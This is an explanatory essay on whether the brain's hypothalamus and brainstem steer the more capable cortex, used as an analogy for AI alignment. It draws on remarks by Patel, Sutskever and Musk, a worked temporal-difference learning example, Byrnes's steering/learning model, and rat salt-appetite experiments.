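# Does a More Capable System Reliably Serve a Less Capable One? The Cortex, the Subcortex and AI Alignment

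## The claim and the brain systems it concerns

AI alignment is the problem of getting an artificial system to pursue what the people in charge of it intend. The problem gets harder when the system is more capable than those people, because they can no longer follow its reasoning well enough to correct it. Some people who think about AI have pointed to the human brain as a case where a less capable system already directs a more capable one. People use the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, to plan careers and prove theorems. Yet much of that ability seems to go into getting food, warmth, sex and other people's approval, and the drives for these things appear to come from much simpler structures underneath. If that description is right, every human brain contains a working solution to at least one alignment problem, and engineers might be able to copy it.

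In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 conversation with the AI researcher, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel wondered whether emotions are "an example of alignment success", since they took shape millions of years ago in a totally different environment and still strongly guide people. His example was the choice of a mate. On his account, the brainstem has a directive to mate with somebody successful but cannot work out what counts as success in the modern world, whereas the cortex can. Patel suggested that the brainstem still "is able to align the cortex", so that the person pursues whatever the cortex recognises as success.

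This is one of the hardest examples for Patel's claim, and Sutskever found it mysterious. He said a desire for food that smells good is easy to explain because smell is a chemical and the body has a sensor for it. The body has no sensor for social standing, so the brain has to piece it together from many bits of information. He knew of no good hypothesis for how evolution made people care about the result.

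Elon Musk made a blunter version of the claim seven years earlier. In The Singju Post's transcript of his September 2018 appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast, he calls the cortex "mostly in service to the limbic system" and adds that people who think their reasoning is in charge are mostly wrong. He wanted AI to become a third layer on top of both. Musk repeated the view to Lex Fridman in *Transcript for Elon Musk* (2024), saying that the cortex is much smarter than the limbic system but still works to make it happy. As evidence, he cited the huge amount of thought people give to sex "without actually seeking procreation". Fridman objected that people also want power and want to relieve suffering. Musk thought the desire for power was limbic too. He partly conceded the point about suffering and granted that there are "fairly cerebral, or higher level goals", such as his own goal of understanding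 the universe.

That exchange shows how easily the claim can become untestable. If a defender may assign any strong desire to the limbic system after the fact, no behaviour could count against the claim. Testing it requires naming the structures and deciding in advance what would count as service and what would not.

### The structures involved

According to *Brain Basics*, a guide from the US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke, the cerebral cortex is about as thick as two or three stacked dimes and does most of the brain's information processing. Its frontal lobes are heavily involved when someone draws up a schedule or imagines the future. The hypothalamus, deep in the brain, is the size of a pearl. *Hierarchical motor control in mammals and machines* (Merel, Botvinick and Wayne, 2019) describes information about the gut, hydration, hormones and blood sugar as arriving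 largely through structures such as the hypothalamus, which pass signals about hunger or arousal on to other regions. The brainstem connects the brain to the spinal cord, and its circuits keep the heart and lungs working and coordinate walking.

The less capable system in this comparison is the hypothalamus and brainstem, together called the "subcortex" here for convenience. They regulate the body and hold innate reflexes and drives. A drive is a tendency to seek or avoid something, such as food, warmth or pain.

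Anatomists use "subcortical" more broadly, and two of the other structures it covers fit badly on either side. The basal ganglia, clusters of cells beneath the cortex, help start and select movements, and they learn which actions bring rewards. The amygdala lies inside the temporal lobe, near the ear. *What makes humanity humane* (2006) recounts experiments in which removing it dramatically altered animals' fighting, fleeing, feeding and sex, while removing other parts of the temporal lobe did not. It attributes the changes to how the animals processed familiarity, which suggests that the amygdala does more than store fixed instincts. *The Brain and Nervous System*, a textbook chapter, groups both structures with the cortex in the cerebrum and puts the hypothalamus in a neighbouring division.

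Dopamine neurons could allow a small brain structure to train a large one. Many of them sit in the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem, and send fibres to the basal ganglia and the frontal cortex. The activity of many dopamine neurons reflects a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. A reward signal is activity that makes the preceding behaviour or thought more likely to recur, and some AI researchers therefore treat the hypothalamus and brainstem as a mostly innate system that trains the rest of the brain.

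Musk's "limbic system" is a much looser term. Rajmohan and Mohandas (2007), in *The limbic system*, trace it to Paul Broca, who in 1878 applied "limbic", from the Latin for border, to a curved rim of the cortex. James Papez proposed a circuit for emotion in 1937 that included the hypothalamus, and Paul MacLean coined "limbic system" in 1952. According to Imam, Kielo and colleagues (2026), in *Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains*, the term still has no agreed list of parts. Their list of its main components includes the amygdala, the hippocampus and the smell cortex, but not the hypothalamus. Taken literally, then, Musk's sentence means that the cortex serves a set of structures that includes several parts of the cortex and may exclude the hypothalamus, the structure most closely tied to hunger. (Imam and colleagues also call the popular story that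 reptile brains stop at the limbic layer "utterly false".) The charitable reading is that he meant the drives, in which case the cortex is better described as serving the subcortex.

### In what sense the cortex is more capable

One measure is the number of neurons. *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014) gives the average human cortex 16.3 billion neurons out of 86 billion in the whole brain. Everything outside the cortex and the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the head that coordinates movement, has 0.7 billion, so the hypothalamus and brainstem together have less than a twentieth as many neurons as the cortex. The total for the whole brain is uncertain, and Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, puts the range of estimates at 61 to 99 billion. An error of that size would not eliminate a gap of more than twenty to one. But neuron counts are a poor guide to ability.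 The African elephant has 257 billion neurons, three times the human number, and 97.5% of them are in its cerebellum.

Studies of animals without a cortex are more informative. Merel and colleagues report that cats and dogs often behave in superficially normal ways after recovering from its removal, and that male rodents without one can still mate and sire pups. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* (2025) adds that rats with almost no neocortex (the bulk of the cortex in mammals) feed, groom, swim and fight, though often at the wrong time or in the wrong place. Jaak Panksepp, who studied emotion in animals, had sixteen graduate students watch pairs of rats for thirty minutes and say which rat in each pair lacked a cortex. *Affect before diagnosis* (2026) reports that twelve chose wrong, mostly because the operated animal looked more engaged and exploratory. The result is striking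 because guessing would have produced about eight errors, but the class was small.

The losses appear in difficult situations. Merel and colleagues quote an early observer who saw cats without a cortex, in the first days after surgery, walk into a corner and keep pushing their heads against the wall until they got out by accident. *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* (2019) notes that rats without a cortex fail at complex spatial tasks and easily get trapped on platforms. Rats with damage to the motor cortex alone cross a stable obstacle course about as well as healthy rats but cannot adapt quickly when the obstacles move. Such damage harms monkeys and humans more, especially their fine control of the hands.

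The cortex is "more capable" in the sense that it lets an animal deal with situations for which it has no ready-made routine, by learning, planning and adjusting to context. This does not mean the cortex is in command. Merel and colleagues cite one scheme of motor control that puts the hypothalamus at the top. Hunger does not seem to need the cortex either. *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* (2019) argues that hunger and thirst arise below it, and cites children born without a cortex who smile, laugh, fuss and cry at appropriate moments. Their behaviour is good evidence that emotional expression survives without the cortex, but weaker evidence about what they feel.

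The brain's motivational centres connect to the brainstem's movement circuits both directly and indirectly, through the basal ganglia or the frontal cortex. When a hungry animal eats, the subcortex may therefore have produced the behaviour without the cortex, which makes it difficult to identify cases where the cortex serves the subcortex.

### What a signal rewards and what it evolved to secure

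Animals are born liking sweet, salty and calorie-dense food and disliking bitter tastes. *A midbrain circuit for high-fat-food induced conditioned taste aversion* (2026) explains that this dislike helps them avoid toxins and spoiled food. The sensor on the tongue detects sweetness, and its signal rewards sweetness. The liking for sweetness presumably spread because it helped animals get energy, which sweet things in nature usually carry.

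Saccharin tastes sweet but supplies no energy, yet its taste releases dopamine in the brain's reward system as the taste of glucose does, according to *Taste Processing* (2020). Rats like saccharin, but they can learn to avoid it. *Brain Signaling of Indispensable Amino Acid Deficiency* (2021) describes experiments in which Garcia and colleagues paired saccharin solutions with gamma radiation, after which the rats avoided the taste they had preferred. Hunger is also checked by more than one signal. Signals from the tongue arrive at once and those from the gut and blood arrive later, so a substance that passes the first check may fail the others.

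### Four relations, with hunger as the example

When a hungry woman remembers that the bakery shuts at six, takes a shortcut and buys a loaf, her cortex serves her subcortex, in the sense that it uses its abilities to get what the subcortex's signals call for. Eating alone is weak evidence of such service, since a cat without a cortex also eats. Convincing evidence would be an animal that reaches food by a route only its cortex can work out, and that plans to get food when an experimenter switches its hunger on and makes other plans when the experimenter switches it off. Researchers can come close to this, because stimulating particular sites in the hypothalamus produces the motivation for particular behaviours.

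Now suppose she decides that the gnawing feeling she has every morning at eleven is nerves, and goes for a walk. Or she moves abroad and comes to see fried crickets as lunch. In reinterpretation, the cortex changes what a signal means to the person, or what would satisfy it. Evidence for this would be a response that changes while the signal stays constant, where the change depends on the cortex. *A Subregion of Insular Cortex Is Required for Rapid Taste-Visceral Integration* (2022) describes an experiment that comes close. Researchers gave rats a drug that causes nausea, then infused sugar solution into their mouths at intervals over 45 minutes. Healthy rats went from accepting the sugar to rejecting it as the drug took effect. Rats with damage to the insular cortex, a region that receives both taste and gut signals, switched later, so the cortex contributed to the change in response to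 the same sugar. But the damaged rats did switch, and they still tended to avoid sugar afterwards, though less strongly than healthy ones. Moreover, a second signal from the body turned the animals against the sugar, so the cortex may only have been helping one bodily signal to correct another.

A hunger striker is a clear example of override, in which the cortex acts against a drive that is still active. To show this, an experimenter has to find that hunger is high while the person refuses food, using a measure other than eating, such as hormone levels or activity in the hypothalamus. Even then, one drive may simply have outweighed another, as when someone turns down cake for fear of a heart attack. A strong case for override would have to rule out any such competing drive, which is difficult in people because their motives are mixed.

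Exploitation means that the cortex obtains or silences a signal without securing the benefit the signal evolved to secure. For example, the woman drinks diet cola to hold off hunger until dinner, and gets the sweetness without the energy. Evidence of exploitation has to include measurements of both the signal and the benefit, showing that the signal changed as if the benefit had arrived when it hadn't. There must also be some sign that the cortex found the shortcut. A rat that drinks saccharin from a bottle in its cage was fooled by an experimenter, whereas the chemists who make and sell sweeteners planned how to produce the taste without the calories.

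The same act can fall under two of these headings. Drinking diet cola serves the liking for sweetness because it provides the taste the signal calls for, but it also exploits that liking because it doesn't provide the calories the signal evolved to secure. Anyone who says that the cortex serves a drive therefore has to say whether they mean that it provides what the signal calls for or what the signal evolved to secure.

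### Evolution and the subcortex as the party served

Patel's remark contains two claims. His comment about emotions that developed millions of years ago concerns whether the whole brain carries out evolution's aims, while his comment about the mate concerns whether a living person's cortex carries out the aims of their brainstem. Sutskever took up the first claim, asking how evolution encodes desires, and Patel replied that the genome is not intelligent. Neither pointed out that the subject had changed.

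The two relations work very differently. Evolution works by selection over many generations, so it cannot intervene during a person's life if they stop doing what spread their ancestors' genes. The subcortex is in the same head as the cortex and continually receives signals about the body, so it can make a person hungry again by mid-afternoon if they had only a diet cola for lunch.

The same behaviour can also count as a success when judged by drives and a failure when judged by reproduction or survival. Musk offered sex without procreation as proof of how faithfully the cortex works for the limbic system. That is reasonable as a claim about drives, because the behaviour satisfies the drive, but it fails as a means of reproduction. Sutskever's observation that hunger guides people badly now that food is abundant is similar. A man who overeats may have a cortex that serves his appetite very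 well, but that appetite evolved under different conditions. Conversely, a patient who forces down a meal despite nausea, because her doctor has told her she must eat, acts against an active drive and improves her chances of survival.

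## How a simple teacher can direct a capable learner

If the cortex serves the subcortex, something has to align the cortex's goals with the subcortex's signals. In his conversation with Patel, Sutskever pictured the genome as a recipe for building a brain, in which one step connects dopamine neurons to the smell sensor. The corresponding step for something as abstract as social standing is much harder to imagine. Sutskever also thought people's more sophisticated social desires evolved fairly recently, which would mean the mechanism didn't need long to appear.

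Sutskever guessed that because each region of the cortex lies in roughly the same place in everyone, the genome might pick out a location and attach reward to whatever activity occurs there. Patel doubted this because other senses take over the visual areas in people born blind, and he would be surprised if those people stopped wanting to be liked. Sutskever raised a stronger objection to his own guess. Surgeons have removed half the brain in some children, and all the usual regions then appeared in the remaining half. A reward tied to a fixed location would miss its target in such a child. Yet the desire to be liked is very reliable, and Sutskever remarked that even people with serious emotional problems tend to care how others see them.

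A solution has to explain both how a reward can lead to a plan and how the reward becomes attached to an idea that the genome cannot specify. Researchers understand the planning part much better.

### Learning from reward prediction errors

In the 1980s the computer scientist Richard Sutton invented an algorithm called temporal difference learning. It keeps an estimate of how much reward will follow from each situation, and corrects the estimate whenever things turn out better or worse than expected. The size of the surprise is the reward prediction error, written δ:

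δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the animal's previous situation, s′ is its current one, and r is the reward it received in between. V(s), the value of a situation, is the learner's current estimate of the reward still to come. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. After each step, the learner adds a fraction α of the error δ to the old value, so V(s) becomes V(s) + αδ.

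Suppose a monkey sees a flash of light, waits, and then gets juice worth 1. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5, and let every value start at 0. On the first trial, the change from flash to wait produces no error, because both have a value of 0. When the juice arrives, δ = 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1, and the value of the wait rises to 0.5.

On the second trial, the step from flash to wait gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 before any juice arrives, which raises the value of the flash to 0.225. The juice then gives a smaller error than before (δ = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5), and the value of the wait rises to 0.75. On the third trial, the first step gives δ = 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.225 = 0.45, so the value of the flash doubles to 0.45, while the error at the juice falls to 0.25.

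After many trials, the wait is worth 1, the flash is worth 0.9 and the juice causes no error. The error now occurs at the flash, which arrives without warning, and equals 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the experimenter then withholds the juice, the error is δ = 0 − 1 = −1.

Wolfram Schultz found much the same pattern when he recorded from dopamine neurons in the midbrains of monkeys in the 1980s and 1990s. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, summarises the results in *Big picture of phasic dopamine* (2021). Unexpected juice caused a burst of dopamine. Once the monkeys had learned that a flash came before the juice, the burst came at the flash instead. If the juice then failed to arrive, dopamine fell below its usual level at the moment the juice was due. Peter Dayan and Read Montague recognised the algorithm in these recordings, and later research built heavily on their 1997 paper about it.

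The algorithm matches the evidence on dopamine imperfectly. During training, the dopamine response to the flash grows faster than the response to the juice shrinks, but in the algorithm the two change at the same rate. Some dopamine neurons also respond to unpleasant events. Animals that have lost the dopamine in their forebrain stop looking for food and eventually starve, though they will eat food placed in their mouths, so dopamine seems to drive action as well as learning. The simple rule also changes a cue's value only through experience, while experiments on salt appetite suggest that a new bodily need can change it immediately. Byrnes has since warned that his article contains important errors, which he says mostly concern which brain structures do what.

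Even so, the formula shows how a simple system can direct a more capable one. The reward r can come from something as crude as a taste sensor, while the value V can depend on anything the learner can represent, including a bakery's closing time. A hungry woman can plan her evening around the bakery's hours without her hypothalamus having any information about them.

But the formula needs r as an input, and no sensor supplies an r for social standing. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, part of his series on brain-like AI, Byrnes argues against the idea that people simply learn to value standing because it brings them food and help, as the flash took on value from the juice. He observes that children crave admiration remarkably early, and in situations where it gets them nothing. Adults would be more pleased to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thought well of them than that an obscure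 official did, even if the official could do far more for them. As far as he knows, the desire appears in every culture, but it seems to be almost absent in some psychopaths. He thinks this looks more like variation in an innate sensitivity, such as sensitivity to pain, than like a useful strategy that nearly everyone learns.

None of these everyday observations is decisive. A person who has learned that admiration from important people is usually useful might well enjoy Tom Hanks's admiration out of habit. The best argument is that children enjoy admiration from an early age, when they have had little time to learn what it is good for.

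### Two subsystems with separate senses

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem consists of the cortex, the striatum (the main input region of the basal ganglia), the amygdala, the cerebellum and a few other areas. It therefore includes the amygdala and most of the basal ganglia, which are hard to place on either side of the cortex–subcortex comparison. He thinks the learning areas begin life with essentially random connections and become useful only through experience. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The genome gives it specific instructions, which Byrnes compares to the "business logic" of a company's software, the rules for particular cases. It triggers reflexes and sends the learning subsystem the signals that train it. Byrnes does not regard either subsystem as an agent with its own aims.

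If the cortex learns from scratch, the difficulty that Sutskever described applies to the genome. A person's concept of a spider is a pattern of activity in cortical neurons, and the genome doesn't determine which neurons those will be. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's term for the question of how abstract symbols get connected to things in the world. The brain has a huge collection of unlabeled concepts, and some of them have to set off the right innate reactions.

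The first part of his answer is that the steering subsystem does its own sensory processing. Visual information goes to the visual cortex, where a person learns to recognise spiders, teapots and handwriting. It also goes to the superior colliculus in the midbrain, which responds to certain motions, faces and threats without having to learn them. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2026) says these innate detectors respond to fairly simple patterns of blobs and moving textures. Such a spider detector would also respond to a centipede, and would miss a dangerous spider that looked odd and kept still. But the genome can build it, because its wiring doesn't depend on anything the animal learns.

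### From a seen spider to the word

A detector like this explains why people flinch at a spider, but not why they shudder when a friend tells them there is one on their back. To explain the shudder, Byrnes proposes circuits he calls thought assessors, each of which learns to predict one innate reaction from whatever the cortex is representing. He expects most of them to be in the striatum and the amygdala.

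When a small dark thing scuttles towards a boy's hand, for example, his superior colliculus responds and he flinches. At that moment his cortex is also representing the eight legs, the cobweb and the word "spider" that his sister is shouting. All of this activity reaches an assessor for flinching, which predicts whether a flinch is coming. The brain then compares the prediction with what he did. If he flinched and the assessor had not predicted it, the connections from the active cortical neurons grow stronger. Over many such events, inputs that help predict flinching keep their influence and irrelevant ones lose it.

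Unlike a reward, which indicates only how well things went, the signal to the flinch assessor indicates which reaction it should have predicted. The brain could train a separate assessor for each reaction that matters, such as laughing, crying or getting goosebumps. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist and former Google DeepMind researcher who has championed the theory, writes in Asterisk that there may be hundreds or thousands of them. One would predict how rewarding a thought is overall, roughly as V does in the formula.

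Marblestone offered this as a reply to Sutskever in *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, a later conversation with Patel on the same podcast. Patel asked how the brain could learn to react to the sentence about the spider when no innate detector had ever marked that sentence as frightening. Marblestone answered that the assessor and the detector have completely different inputs. The detector receives blobs and motion, while the assessor receives the cortex's concepts, and the concept of a spider is active when someone sees one, hears the word or reads a book about them. An assessor trained on spiders the person has seen therefore also responds when a spider is only mentioned.

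The last step lets the assessor influence behaviour. Its output travels back down to the hypothalamus and brainstem, where it can set off the reaction it predicts. The boy's heart speeds up at the word alone. The steering subsystem cannot represent the fact that a spider is behind him, but it has responded to that fact because a learned circuit translated it into one of the few signals the subsystem can use.

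Something has to stop the fear from attaching to whatever else the boy was thinking about. Byrnes suggests that the detector also pulls his attention to the spider, which clears out any daydream before the assessor updates, and that the assessor stops learning altogether while he is only imagining or remembering things. In the comments on *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a critic thought this still predicted fears that people don't develop. If a spider lands on an old exercise bike in the basement, the person is looking at the bike too, but nobody comes away afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes accepts that one such event makes the bike weak evidence of danger, but he thinks the effect is too small to notice. He expects that five spiders on five bikes would produce noticeable unease, which an experimenter could check.

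### From spiders to standing

Marblestone gives the social example of feeling ashamed when he describes a theory badly on a podcast and imagines its author, the eminent AI researcher Yann LeCun, listening with irritation. No genome contains information about LeCun or podcasts. But if the steering subsystem has some crude innate signs of friendliness, anger or rank, assessors can learn to predict them. The cortical neurons that matter for status are then the ones that help to predict those signs, wherever in the cortex they are, so the same mechanism would work in a child with half a brain.

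Newly hatched geese may show the principle in a simpler form. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling becomes attached to a conspicuous object nearby, usually its mother, and then follows it. Byrnes suggests that a crude innate detector picks out something roughly mother-like and trains an assessor on whatever the gosling is seeing. Training stops permanently when this period ends. The assessor can then recognise one particular goose, which the detector never could, and its output can be used to reward the gosling for staying near her. The detector is so crude that goslings also attach to boots and boxes. Byrnes finds his explanation plausible but says he hasn't read enough imprinting research to know whether it is right.

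His proposal for the desire to be liked is more elaborate. Suppose a woman likes a man called Ahmed, who turns, meets her eye and smiles. Innate detectors register that another person is present, and for a fraction of a second her cortex stops attending to her own bodily feelings. Her concept of pleasure, which normally follows those feelings, can now respond to other things. She has learned that smiling goes with pleasure, so Ahmed's smile weakly activates the concept, and an assessor trained on her own pleasure responds. The steering subsystem receives this signal of pleasure just when it has registered someone else, so its circuitry can treat the pleasure as his. Because she likes him, it produces a reward. The assessor doesn't update during these moments, because otherwise it would gradually learn that other people's smiles don't predict her own pleasure.

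Ahmed is looking at her, so he is probably thinking about her too. A circuit that rewards her when he is pleased will often be rewarding her when he is pleased with her, and Byrnes thinks much of people's status-seeking and norm-following comes from this. In *Social drives 1* he divides the proposed circuit's effects into four kinds of reward: sympathy, approval, schadenfreude and provocation.

If this is right, Patel's description of the brainstem needs changing. He imagined the brainstem issuing a directive to mate with somebody successful and the cortex working out who counts as successful. In Byrnes's model, the steering subsystem can't represent success, so it can't hold a directive about it. For approval, it has something closer to a rule that rewards a person when someone she likes seems pleased and is probably paying attention to her. If she finds that published papers please the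 people she admires, reward learning may lead her to spend years writing them.

### Evidence from cell types, birdsong and flies

A brain built this way should have a fairly uniform learner and a steering subsystem with many specialized parts. Marblestone told Patel that those parts would show up as different cell types, because neurons that connect correctly without learning need distinctive surface proteins. These proteins make two neurons form a synapse when they touch, and a cell's type determines which proteins it has.

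Atlases of the whole mouse brain published by several groups in 2023 fit that expectation. They sort neurons by which genes are active in them and identify thousands of distinct populations. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, report that neurons are most varied in the brainstem, the hypothalamus, the thalamus and the pallidum (an output region of the basal ganglia), not in the cortex or cerebellum, which have the most neurons. Different areas of the cortex are largely made from the same few cell types, while most small clusters in the hypothalamus and brainstem have types of their own. As the number of neurons increases, the number of types grows more slowly in learning regions than in steering regions. The preprint compares enlarging the cortex to adding parameters to an AI model without rewriting its code, which could explain how the human cortex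 reached twice the size of a chimpanzee's in only six million years.

These counts are good evidence that the genome specifies the hypothalamus and brainstem in great detail, but much weaker evidence that those structures teach the cortex. For swallowing alone, the brainstem must coordinate dozens of muscles with breathing, and it would need specialised cells for that even if the cortex learned nothing from them. The thalamus, which passes signals to and from the cortex, is also among the most varied regions, but the preprint's definitions of the two subsystems leave it out. The interpretation is also not independent of Byrnes, whom Chen and Macosko thank for the idea of the two subsystems and for help with the writing.

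The preprint cites more direct evidence from experiments in which activating particular groups of cells in rodents' steering regions produced thirst, itch, nausea or even a state resembling social isolation. In human patients, electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus has caused despair and shame. An innate circuit for shame is therefore plausible, but these cases don't show how the thought of an irritated colleague would activate it.

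Songbirds provide the best evidence that a reward can depend on something the animal has learned. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. As Marblestone recounts in Asterisk, some of its dopamine neurons signal whether a note was closer to the remembered song or further from it. No sensor could detect this, because the right song differs from one tutor to the next. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals, and it performs what it has already learned. Marblestone thinks the bird first trains something like a thought assessor to judge the match and then uses it to train the singing. The recordings show that the brain compares the two songs and signals the result with dopamine, but they don't show that an innate reaction trained the part that makes the comparison. They also show that the learner helps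 calculate its own reward, which is useful if the bird remembers its tutor's song well but harmful if it doesn't.

In Marblestone's fruit fly example, about twenty kinds of dopamine neuron each send teaching signals to particular compartments of the mushroom body, a structure that learns associations between smells and events. One compartment can thus learn what predicts food while another learns what predicts harm. This resembles a set of assessors with a trainer for each, though the fly can sense these events directly. According to MIT's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*, Mark Harnett's team trained mice to control chosen neurons through a brain-computer interface and found signals that instruct neurons individually. This makes finely targeted teaching in mammals more plausible, although it doesn't show that the hypothalamus or brainstem is the teacher.

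The general idea is also older than Byrnes's theory. Marblestone cites a 2012 computational model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman in which an infant begins with only a simple innate cue for detecting when one thing sets another in motion. The cue picks out hands, because hands usually do the moving. If the infant also has an innate face detector, it can then work out where people are looking by assuming that eyes tend to follow hands.

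### What is still conjecture

Marblestone told Patel that the theory is "very speculative" and that he found it hard to name the next experiment. In Asterisk he estimates that testing it properly would take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes calls the two-subsystem picture, the innate detectors and the learned predictors "rock-solid". He feels fairly good about the role of attention, but describes his proposals for specific social circuits as much newer and "oversimplified at best". He doesn't know where the signal for the presence of another person is, but guesses that it is in a cluster in the front of the hypothalamus. To find it, he suggests locating an innate face detector, tracing its outputs and studying the targets one at a time.

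"Rock-solid" is too strong a description of the predictors as a general theory of human motives. It is reasonable to believe that animals learn to predict innate reactions, as a dog does when it salivates at the sound of its dinner bowl. The claim that such circuits connect every important innate reaction to abstract concepts goes well beyond that, and nobody has yet identified an assessor for shame or approval in a human brain.

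Other accounts of social motives are simpler. One of Byrnes's readers suggested that people have innate responses to facial expressions and tones of voice, which would make approval much more like a smell. Byrnes replied that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. This counts heavily against a theory based on faces alone, but less against one that includes voices.

Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021) question whether reward is the right starting point. Following Adam Smith, they separate the wish for a good reputation from the sense that one should behave in a certain way. Someone who cared only about reputation would want only to appear to follow the rules. Yet people also conform to others' expectations without expecting or seeking any reward, social or otherwise. Byrnes's model can explain part of this, because a reward can shape a person's motives without being her goal.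 The woman who returns a lost wallet when nobody is watching may have learned to find honesty attractive in itself. But if any selfless act can be attributed to past approval, the theory becomes as hard to test as Musk's remarks about the limbic system.

Some researchers propose a dedicated norm system, which *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes as a set of mechanisms for learning the rules of one's community, obeying them and punishing people who break them. Such a system would explain punishment more directly than a desire for approval does. A reader of *Social drives 2* pressed Byrnes on this weakness in the approval account, arguing that approval can keep people punishing rule-breakers once the practice exists but cannot start it, especially when the offence is as harmless as wearing bad clothes. Byrnes called this good pushback and proposed that the social patterns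 first arise from non-social causes. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* gives approval a larger role, arguing that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history and so passed norms on. This fits well with Byrnes's theory, but it assumes that approval is rewarding, which is what he set out to explain.

### Why influence does not guarantee service

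If the model is entirely correct, the steering subsystem strongly influences what the cortex learns to want. But the cortex could still fail to provide what the drives evolved to secure, and sometimes even what their signals call for.

One reason is that an assessor learns whatever predicts the innate reaction, even when that reaction is mistaken. The gosling that follows a boot learned correctly from a mistaken reaction. An innate reaction can also stop being useful after it evolves. Chen and Macosko give the example of caribou, which time their migration by the length of the day, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. The warming climate has changed when the plants grow, but the caribou still leave at the same time of year. A better learner wouldn't fix this and might make it worse, since it would pursue the outdated goal more efficiently.

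In the model, the steering subsystem also relies on the learner for information. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes describes a child who is frightened when an unfamiliar adult comes close. If the adult is kind and plays for a while, the fear subsides and the assessors learn to predict comfort. On the next visit they predict comfort immediately, and their prediction overrides the innate alarm. This is sensible, because the cortex can tell one adult from another much better than the brainstem can. But a cortex that is wrong about who is safe can also switch off the alarm.

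Byrnes sees a limit on how far such errors can go. The cortex learns its picture of the world by predicting what will happen, not by adopting whatever beliefs feel best, so someone who knows that her friend Sally is miserable generally can't decide that Sally is happy and enjoy the thought. But she can stop thinking about Sally, or stop visiting her. Byrnes grants that people do this, and cites workers who burn out and leave jobs caring for traumatised people.

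The arrangement probably works better when wrong predictions are corrected quickly. In Byrnes's account of digestion, the brainstem starts producing enzymes because an assessor predicts a meal, but it stops if no food arrives, which the body can detect within minutes. The body has no comparable test for whether a flatterer is sincere, and the person he flatters may keep feeling rewarded for years.

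## Experiments in which the cortex pursues bodily needs

Byrnes's model explains how a hypothalamus with no information about bakeries could still direct a cortex that has it. Most experiments testing whether brains work this way use rats and mice. Researchers in several laboratories have switched on a need in animals and seen them change what they pursue, but there is little evidence that this change depends on the cortex.

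### A sudden appetite for salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, chose salt because a well-fed laboratory rat never runs short of it. They fitted each of twelve female rats with a tube that squirted liquid into its mouth. Whenever a metal lever slid out of one wall and a tone sounded, the rat got a squirt of brine about three times as salty as seawater, which normal rats find disgusting. A lever on the opposite wall and a different sound came before sugar water. Nothing followed a third lever. The liquid arrived whatever the rats did.

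After at least fifty pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall when it appeared.

One night Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with a diuretic and a hormone that together imitate the body's signals of severe sodium deficiency. The next day they presented the levers again, this time with no liquid. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared and were sniffing and gnawing it within seconds. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, and one rat went to the spot before the lever came out. They treated the sugar lever and the blank lever much as before, so the injections had not simply made them more active or more attracted to levers in general.

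The rats did not taste the brine again until later in the session. They now licked their lips at it, and such signs of enjoyment were forty times as common as on any previous day. When their sodium had returned to normal, some of their aversion to the lever returned, although they had not tasted brine of that strength since the day of the test.

The group had only twelve rats, but essentially all of them changed in the same way, and the result fits older work. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) describes rats that had learned to associate a sour or bitter flavour with salt. When they first became sodium deficient, they sought out that flavour on its own, before they had tasted any salt while deficient. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge, however, that earlier practice with the sugar lever may have made it easier for their rats to find a piece of metal attractive.

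### Why ordinary reward learning predicts the opposite

Suppose a squirt of brine is worth −1. In temporal difference learning, the lever's value is near −1 after fifty pairings, and only a new prediction error can change it. No new error has occurred by the morning after the injection, so the rat should avoid the lever as much as it did the day before. The value should rise only after several squirts of brine that the rat now enjoys, but the actual rats changed their behavior before tasting any.

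Robinson and Berridge use a formula that adds the missing step. For a cue with nothing further to come after it, the formula reduces to

value now = r + log κ

where r is the learned value and κ stands for the current state of the body. In the state in which the rat was trained, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the old value of −1 stands. If sodium deficiency raises κ to 20, the (natural) logarithm is about 3 and the value jumps to +2. The addition is essential, since multiplying −1 by 20 would make the lever more repulsive than ever.

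The formula describes the reversal but doesn't fully explain it. κ had to rise for the salt lever and stay the same for the sugar lever, but nothing in the formula distinguishes the two levers. Robinson and Berridge's explanation is that the lever brings back a sensory memory of saltiness, which the brain stores separately from the memory that saltiness was unpleasant. The body's state then gives the remembered taste a new value.

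Another approach makes reward depend on the body's needs. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) gives a learning agent a drive function that tracks how far the body is from balance. This can make a salty taste rewarding to a sodium-depleted animal. But a depleted rat looking at the lever hasn't tasted anything yet, so the model also needs some way for the cue to gain value before the rat tastes the salt.

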